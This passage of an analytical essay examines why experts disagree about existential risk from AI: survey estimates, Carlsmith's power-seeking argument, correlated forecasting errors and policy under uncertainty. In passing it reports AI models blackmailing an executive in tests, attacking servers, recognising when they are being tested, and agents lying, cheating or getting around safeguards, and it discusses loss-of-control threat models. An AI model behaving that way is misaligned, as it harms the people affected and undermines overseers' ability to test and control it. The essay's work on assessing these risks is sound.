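| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers | The same | None | 10% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.4% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Specialists | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | Sceptics | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
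| Collaboration, 2023 | Concerned | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Experts | Death of more than 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |

The estimates cover different events, which can explain some of the spread. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would count for the 2026 panel but not as extinction, while a permanent loss of human control that killed no one would count only for AI Impacts. But the two groups in the 2023 collaboration answered the same question after discussing it together, and their medians still differed by a factor of about 170.

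### Six probabilities multiplied

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) divides its argument into six claims and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. This breakdown can help find where such people disagree.

| Claim, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
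| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it disempowers all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 per cent. The total covers only the risk from misaligned AI that seeks power, so it leaves out, for example, people using AI to make weapons.

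Other researchers reviewed the argument and gave their own overall estimates, which ranged from less than 0.001 per cent to more than 77 per cent. All of them had read the same document, so unfamiliarity with the argument can't explain their disagreement.

Multiplication makes a spread like this easy to produce. Suppose that one forecaster gives 80 per cent to each of the six claims and another gives 40 per cent:

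- first forecaster: 0.8⁶ ≈ 26 per cent
- second forecaster: 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.4 per cent

If one person's probability were twice another's at each of six steps, neither would seem unreasonable on any single claim, but their totals would differ by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. If it were three times the other's at each step, their totals would differ by a factor of 729.

This full compounding happens only if the same forecaster is higher at every step. If a coin toss decided who was higher each time, many of the differences would cancel, and the totals would typically differ by a factor of about 5.5 (2 to the power of √6). The spread among Carlsmith's reviewers is wide enough to suggest that something more general, such as how readily a person believes in unprecedented events, pushes many of each reviewer's answers in the same direction.

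Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the reviewer who gave more than 77 per cent, distrusts the method. He argues that people seldom give a claim a probability as high as 98 per cent even when they should, so a long list of claims tends to push the overall estimate down. A list also leaves out other routes to the same result. His complaint is fair, but dropping the list doesn't establish what the overall estimate should be.

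*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four components instead of Carlsmith's six. Its scenarios use rough guesses for each component, chosen to fit the totals that well-known experts had already given, from Yann LeCun's 0 per cent to Eliezer Yudkowsky's almost 100 per cent. Because the decomposition can fit all of these totals, it doesn't help to choose between them. Carlsmith's version, like Sherwood's list of possible errors, is still useful for locating a disagreement, but for most of Carlsmith's claims no measurement could settle it.

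### Why experts disagree

The sceptics may not know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that some saw AI as a controllable tool and others as an agent that people might not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea at the centre of Carlsmith's fourth claim, and the people least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned.

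Field surveyed everyone at a single point in time, so the results can't show whether learning about AI safety makes experts worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about it, and people who find it silly may soon stop reading.

The 2023 collaboration comes closer to doing so, because the sceptics spent weeks on the concerned group's best arguments and hardly changed their minds. The institute had chosen these sceptics for their firm views, and a less committed AI researcher might respond differently. Even so, ignorance can't be the whole explanation. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers on systems that automate AI research. They knew the subject as well as anybody and still disagreed about intelligence explosions, so ignorance probably doesn't explain their disagreement either.

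In its full report on the collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute found some evidence against lack of effort or misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement. Different expectations about events before 2030 explained little of it. The two groups differed more about the longer term and about where the burden of proof lies. Sceptics wanted strong evidence before accepting that something unprecedented would happen within a century, while the concerned group thought that building something more capable than humans was dangerous until somebody showed otherwise.

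In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress is riskier because society has less time to adapt. Panelists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into action before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts was uncertainty within each expert's own answers and half was disagreement between experts. An outsider who adopts one expert's range, even if it reflects all of that expert's uncertainty, therefore misses about half of the variation.

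### Looking for shared errors

Climate scientists also disagree when interviewed individually, as the 14 experts in Zickfeld's study did. But they were judging the same physical evidence, including satellite readings, ocean temperatures and ice cores, which Sherwood's team later combined without needing the interviews. For AI catastrophe, opinions are often the main evidence, and there is little else to combine.

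Many of the opinions also have common origins. Carlsmith describes his report as a version of a "core argument" that has inspired much of the concern about misaligned AI. A mistake in that argument would probably raise the estimates of safety researchers, of the specialists who debated superforecasters, and of anyone in the AI Impacts surveys who found it convincing. Superforecasters and sceptical engineers may share an error that makes their estimates too low. Both groups tend to expect the future to resemble the past, which is usually a good assumption but would mislead them both if AI turns out to be an exception.

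The institute's tournament also linked estimates to one another. Participants could earn rewards for correctly guessing what others would answer. This is a sensible way to encourage care when a winning bet on extinction could not be paid, but it also gives people a reason to stay near the answer they expect others to give. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 per cent.

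Friendship and employment can have a similar effect. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. In Omni's summary of the answers, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest figures, 60 to 80 per cent, come from three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg. They may have reached their views separately, but a reader would want to know whether they did before counting their answers as three independent estimates.

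A standard formula shows how much shared error costs. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If their errors are uncorrelated, the 1,580 researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey count as 1,580 independent estimates. If the correlation between any two researchers' errors is only 0.1, they count as about 10, and surveying another million people would not raise the number above 10. The 0.1 is invented, and nobody has measured the real value. But a large sample mainly reduces errors that respondents make independently, and shared errors matter most here.

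AI models are an extreme case of estimates that are not independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their answers centred on about 10 per cent, the same as the median in the latest survey of researchers. This agreement is less impressive than it would be if the models had investigated the matter separately, because they learned from overlapping text that includes the arguments about AI risk and probably reports of the earlier surveys. If each pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.5, all 241 would be worth about as much as two independent estimates. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates, though it widened their uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk.

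The Forecasting Research Institute now also publishes forecasts from four leading AI models. In September 2026, their median probability that AI would cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 6 per cent, three times the human experts' figure. The individual models ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. Models can update their forecasts every day, but they have no observations of a catastrophe that the experts lack.

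Laboratory results are the best candidates for an independent line of evidence. Researchers designed many of the tests with the core argument in mind, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sorts its evidence under claims closely related to Carlsmith's. But the argument influences only which tests researchers run, not whether a model blackmails an executive or attacks another company's servers. The tests also have sources of error that a survey of researchers doesn't share, such as artificial scenarios and models that recognise they are being tested.

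These results bear on only part of the product. If experiments convinced Carlsmith that some misaligned systems would certainly seek power in high-impact ways, his fourth probability would rise from 65 to 100 per cent, and his total from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent. If they convinced him that this had only a 10 per cent chance, his total would fall to 0.8 per cent. Either result would be real progress, but it would not help with the fifth claim, about whether people could stop the systems in time. Many of the panel's forecasters disagreed about that claim.

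Sherwood's team could use the ice-age temperatures because they could calculate how probable those temperatures were for each value of λ. To use a survey in the same way, a researcher would need to know how probable a median answer of 10 per cent would be if the true risk were 1 per cent, and how probable it would be if the true risk were 40 per cent. Nobody knows either probability. AI researchers could easily give much the same answers in both cases, and if so, nobody can use their answers to distinguish between the two.

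### Scoring the forecasters on nearer questions

Forecasters can reasonably reply that their judgement can be tested before 2100. People who make many predictions can show whether they deserve trust by their accuracy on nearer-term questions, which is how meteorologists earned credibility.

The fullest test so far is *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores participants' forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Across all subjects combined, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public.

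Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that superforecasters underestimated it more. AI models scored much higher than either group had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6 per cent.

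This favours the more worried group only modestly. The specialists gave the Olympiad result about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, but also thought it unlikely. All the AI misses may come from one mistake about how quickly language models would improve, so their probability ratios shouldn't be multiplied as if the misses were independent. The misses also concern what AI can do, and a forecaster can misjudge the speed of progress but still be right about its danger. The institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on the nearer-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

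The 2026 panel's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as probable with rapid progress as with slow progress, which gives a rough idea of how much speed matters. If a sceptic from the 2023 collaboration accepted that factor in full, their estimate would rise from 0.12 to 0.6 per cent. The concerned group's estimate of 20 per cent would still be about 33 times as high.

To test the rest of the gap, forecasters need questions about whether capable systems turn against people and whether people can stop them. Participants in the 2023 collaboration looked for such questions that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether an organisation like METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by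 only about one point.

Smaller disasters may not help decide between the two groups' forecasts either. The 2026 panel estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or at least $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, so such an event would surprise neither group.

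## Whether agreement on AI risk could form, and what to do without it

If neither more surveys nor the next few years of events will get the two groups to agree, governments will have to choose policies while the experts still disagree. Some conclude that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction. Others hope that scientists will agree in time on something narrower, and still others think the stakes are too high to wait for agreement.

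### Numbers without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI, though they accept forecasting as an academic exercise. Their argument is partly about legitimacy. They say a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and in a liberal democracy that explanation should not rely on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned the open release of AI models, for example, the people who lost access would deserve a better reason than an expert's guess that the risk is 10 per cent.

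Past cases can be used to justify a probability. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and using a different set of records might change the estimate by 20 per cent. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither shows whether developers can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They are right about this, and comparisons with the Neanderthals have the same problem.

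A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory. Astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the probability of large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to ruin farming worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI. Carlsmith's six steps don't provide one, because he estimates the probability of each step by judgement.

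That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the estimates of a fairly worried specialist and a fairly relaxed superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. Participants included few quantitative models in their written reasons. Some imagined an AI that talked its operators into handing over critical systems, and others an AI that left for space because it could find more resources there.

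### Whether a track record could help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is not enough reason to trust an unexplained estimate of a rare risk, because no realistic record would reveal whether the forecaster exaggerates such risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would score higher, a judge would need about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another common rule.

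These numbers are so large because the forecasters' methods differ on only one question in a hundred, and luck on the rest hides the difference. Under the logarithmic score, roughly a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and every event had a true probability below 1 per cent. The cautious forecaster would expect ten of the thousand events to happen, and only about five would. A judge could detect exaggeration by asking, for instance, about rare accidents or bankruptcies. The harder problem is that skill at predicting bankruptcies may not carry over to AI.

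Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster may prefer the upper end of their range. But a high number can be an accurate summary of lopsided doubt. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand, but allows a 10 per cent chance that it is one in two:

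0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

They think the danger is most likely tiny, but their overall probability is 5 per cent, and that is not an exaggeration. Another person could give the same 5 per cent with far less doubt about it, and a minister who heard only the number could not tell the two apart. Politicians may also interpret such numbers differently from forecasters. When she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15 per cent.

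Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are strong enough to rule out treating 5 or 10 per cent as a measured risk, but they don't show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and no past cases or established theory support that claim either. They justify holding the risk estimates to a stricter standard than their own claim by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but a person who fears an irreversible disaster could just as reasonably place the burden on whoever wants to build the system.

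They propose that governments adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied in the comments that governments should also ask whether those policies would help if the risk were high. Another reader pointed out that climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody tries to limit warming and compare policies with it. AI researchers have no such baseline, because even a company that cared nothing about catastrophe would do some work to make its systems do what users want, as part of making a good product.

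### Slow science and fast systems

In 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence published a reply subtitled *Will we agree about AI risks in time?* Its author is far more worried about extinction than Narayanan and Kapoor, but has some sympathy with their standard of evidence. The essay compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about where a defendant was even though they do provide weak evidence. Science has similarly strict rules, which make it slow, as the eight decades between Arrhenius and Charney suggest. But the rules also allow people who started with different beliefs to accept the same findings. The author fears that if governments relaxed these rules, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful laws on AI.

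Yet the author thinks that following these rules could get people killed, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year made software developers slightly slower. When the author's colleagues tried to test tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because developers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of doing their normal tasks without AI.

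The essay says that the evidence on AI will almost certainly never be as strong as the evidence that greenhouse gases warm the planet or that tobacco causes lung cancer. Its goal is only enough agreement to support serious technical standards before it is too late, and it gives several reasons for hope. People used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and those questions are now settled. The public record contains thousands of examples of agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards. Much useful research is also easy but hasn't been done.

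This is encouraging, but the settled questions were unusually easy to answer, because people only had to wait and see what developers did. Nobody can safely wait to see whether a far more capable system would escape control. The author also suggests that AI could speed up scientific agreement along with everything else. It may speed up experiments, but if it speeds up the development of new systems equally, researchers will stay as many generations behind. People also need time to check one another's results and negotiate a standard.

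Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a reason to expect more time. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and diffusion, which is its spread through society. Diffusion may require new laws, new habits and reorganised companies, and they argue that it is slow where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

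If powerful AI spreads that slowly, researchers can study each stage before the next one arrives. The argument works well for hospitals and courts, but less well for AI companies, which use their newest systems before anyone outside sees them. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. A catastrophe that began inside such a company could happen before customers adopted its newest systems.

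### Acting before agreement

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Representatives of about 30 countries advise it, and it reviews research without recommending policies. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act on limited evidence, they may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, they may be unprepared or too late to prevent the harm. The 2026 edition describes the same dilemma and doesn't try to resolve it.

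The case for acting early is clearest in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Its authors include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

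Chan and colleagues argue that if this happens, which they don't claim is certain, governments will have no time to start preparing. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build, and some protections can't be sped up much. For example, AI might help people design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus would spread by itself, while health workers would have to give the vaccine to one person at a time. In 1979 Verner Suomi similarly warned about waiting for visible warming.

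Much of their plan is to collect information now and prepare stronger powers for later. Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how they oversee it. Independent auditors might work inside the companies, much as American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants. Governments would also develop ways to pause particular computing jobs or limit how much capabilities can rise in a given period, which GovAI's summary of the paper (2026) calls a speed limit. They would start using these measures as evidence of the benefits and risks emerged.

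Precaution also has costs, some of which Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Slower progress could delay cures that AI would otherwise bring years or decades sooner. A government could misuse its powers by holding back every company except a favourite. Early alarm can also make later action harder. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the most vocal people in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme measures without evidence to justify them, which he thinks made a backlash inevitable. Such measures would restrict his company, but he also takes the risk seriously.

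Narayanan and Kapoor object to the reasoning itself. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, then even a tiny probability of it justifies almost any expense, much as Pascal argued that the smallest chance of God's existence justified belief. One way to avoid this is to put a finite value on the loss and calculate how probable a catastrophe must be before a measure is worth its cost:

minimum probability = cost of measure / (loss × share of the risk removed)

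The table uses invented figures and a loss of $100 trillion.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and investigating incidents | $1 billion | 1% | 0.1% |
| A long pause in development | $1 trillion | 50% | 2% |

With these figures, both groups in the 2023 collaboration could support reporting, even the sceptics, who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent. Only the concerned group could support a pause. People can therefore agree on measures that impose little burden without agreeing on that probability. They still have to estimate how much each measure would help, which may be just as hard. Some opponents of a pause think it would increase the risk.

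### Narrower claims

People who disagree sharply about extinction have already worked together on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Chan and colleagues list Narayanan and Kapoor among its authors, alongside Bengio and Hinton. Contributors to such a long report need not endorse every sentence, but their collaboration shows that they don't disagree about everything.

The 2026 report came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It found that AI systems had improved quickly at mathematics, programming and working alone, although their abilities remained uneven. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. The report found that systems showed early signs of the behaviour needed for a loss of control, but were not capable enough to cause one. It left open how likely a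 loss of control is, because some experts find it implausible and others find it likely enough to deserve attention.

Chan and colleagues agree on more, but about a narrower subject, the automation of AI research.

| Subject | What they agree on | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | AI will do much more of the research within a few years | Whether it will soon do all of it |
| Returns to research | Past data suggest that automated research could speed itself up | The true value of r, because the data are limited |
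| Compute | Researchers need it to test new ideas | Whether experiments must grow as models grow |
| Hard-to-automate tasks | They need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough | Which tasks they are, and how much they would slow progress |
| Training time | Training a leading model can take three months or more | How far developers can work around this |
| Control | Losing control could, at the extreme, lead to extinction | How likely that is |

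The paper's main text doesn't give a probability for an intelligence explosion or for extinction. Its most striking number, a tenfold speedup in AI progress within about 18 months, depends on r, the overall return to research. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. The speedup would happen if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. If r were about 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use, AI progress would continue at today's pace.

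Chan's team, citing Cunningham and colleagues, accept that the feedback loop is still too weak for an intelligence explosion, but they think it is probably getting close to strong enough. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Both want better data on the loop, so new figures from AI companies could narrow their disagreement.

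Some apparent disagreements come from differing definitions. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows mathematically that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. Three-month training runs would prevent such growth, but not necessarily the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe, because their definition requires only that years of progress fit into months.

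People may agree on the facts and still disagree about what they mean. According to a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see AI companies' use of AI in their own research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

The joint paper's many famous names are also weaker evidence than they seem. The organisers of Charney's study looked for scientists without a settled view, whereas several of this paper's authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had already argued that the danger deserved serious attention. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and dismisses the risk of extinction, is not an author. The participation of senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic is stronger evidence, because they are asking for closer supervision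 of their own employers.

Defining a claim so that it is easier to settle can also make it less relevant. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They prefer forecasts of effects on jobs or military spending, which are harder to define but matter more to governments.

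Reporting by companies is the measure most likely to satisfy all sides. It would help Naam and Chan's team measure the feedback loop, and it would meet Narayanan and Kapoor's condition if the information were useful even when the risk was negligible. Figures on research spending would show how fast AI is improving, but not whether people can control it. Cotra and Piper, in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, want researchers to spend less time proving that current systems are safe and more time working out how to tell whether future ones are dangerous. Sceptics could help design such tests and say in advance which result would change their minds.
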